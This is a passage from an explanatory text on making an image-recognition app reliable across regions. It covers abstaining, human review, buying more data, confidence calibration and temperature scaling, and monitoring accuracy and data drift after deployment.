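Leaving out region C raises the app's accuracy from 80.8% to 85.4% on the photographs it answers, although the app is no better at recognising any of them. Excluding the region makes sense where a wrong answer is worse than none, but it removes the service from people the dataset already underrepresents. The developers should at least report how many users they excluded alongside the higher accuracy.

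Declining to answer removes 14 of every 30 errors in region C, but also 6 of every 70 correct answers. The developers have to report the share of photographs answered as well as the accuracy, because an app could reach 100% accuracy by answering only the easiest photograph.

Human help gives the best result in this example but takes time and money. If users send a million photographs a year, helpers would receive 60,000 from region C, which would take 500 hours at 30 seconds each. The helpers would need to know local objects, and users would have to agree to let strangers see their homes. Handing over to a person is also useless when nobody has time to react, such as when someone steps in front of a forklift.

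Of the four options, only adding images improves the model itself. If errors in region C fell as quickly as they did for animals in *Representation Matters*, cutting the error rate from 30% to 20% would mean increasing the training images from 4,000 to about 9,500. At GeoDE's price of $1.08 each, the extra 5,500 would cost about $5,900. The number actually needed could be very different, so it would be sensible to buy 1,000 first and retest. In the meantime, the app could decline to answer in region C or use human helpers there.

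### How far to trust a model's confidence

Declining to answer works only if the app can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Most classifiers give a confidence with each label, and a model is well calibrated if these figures match its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. A common measure of the mismatch sorts the answers into groups b by confidence and averages the differences:

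calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group b) × |accuracy in b − confidence in b|

Suppose that in region C, the app is about 90% confident on 80% of the photographs and gets 80% of those right. On the remaining 20%, it is about 50% confident and gets 30% right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 12 points. Developers who accepted only the answers with about 90% confidence would expect about one error in ten but get two.

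Temperature scaling, a simple correction, divides the model's raw scores for the labels by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If only two labels are possible and their scores differ by 3, the model is 95% confident with T = 1 and 82% confident with T = 2, but it predicts the same label. Developers choose T to fit held-back images, so if those come mostly from region A, the corrected confidence may still be too high in region C.

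In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested such corrections on 420 models and eight tasks, with changes in location, population, scanner and other conditions. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Averaging the outputs of several models also improved calibration.

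For a single model, the most effective method was to include a small number of unrelated pictures, such as close-ups of textures, when fitting the correction. Methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily do much better than simpler ones. Improving calibration on shifted images often made it worse on familiar ones, so if the app used a single correction everywhere, making its confidence more reliable in region C could make it less reliable in region A.

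Roschewitz and colleagues studied methods for cases where developers have no images from the new setting, but the app's developers will have 900 labelled photographs from region C. They could use half to choose the confidence below which the app declines to answer, and the other half to check the result. With only half left for checking, they would need more photographs to keep the three-point margin. Even a well-chosen cutoff won't catch mistakes the app makes with high confidence, such as labelling a charcoal stove as a plant pot.

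### Noticing that users or scenes have changed

A test result describes the users and scenes at the time of the test. Cappi and colleagues call staying representative over time *data currency*, and note that it depends on how people use the system after the dataset is built. A new phone camera can change the images even if the users and their homes stay the same.

Developers can detect some changes without labeling new images. If region C's share of the photographs rises from 30% to 45% while region A's falls from 30% to 15%, the app's average accuracy drops from 80.8% to 77.8%, even though its accuracy has not fallen in any region. The developers can calculate this from the regional totals. They can also monitor the mix of phone models, how often the app gives each label or declines to answer, and the distance between new images and those in the last test.

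Label-free checks can miss a fall in accuracy within a region, for example when a new kind of charger becomes popular and the app confidently calls it something else. To catch this, people have to label a fresh random sample regularly. With 300 labelled photographs a month, the developers would know the average accuracy to within about 4.5 points, so they would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a five-point fall in the first month. Detecting smaller falls, or falls in a single region, would take several months of data. Running more checks also produces more false alarms. If the developers check 20 slices each month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will get about one a month on average.

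The average can also rise because people stop using the app when it works poorly for them. If half the users in region C stopped, the average among the remaining photographs would rise from 80.8% to 82.7%. The developers should therefore track how many people in each region stop using the app.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. According to the regulation's text on the Future of Life Institute site, the Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. A useful plan for the app would name who reviews the monthly results and set the accuracy at which the app declines more photographs from a region or stops answering there until the developers have retested it.
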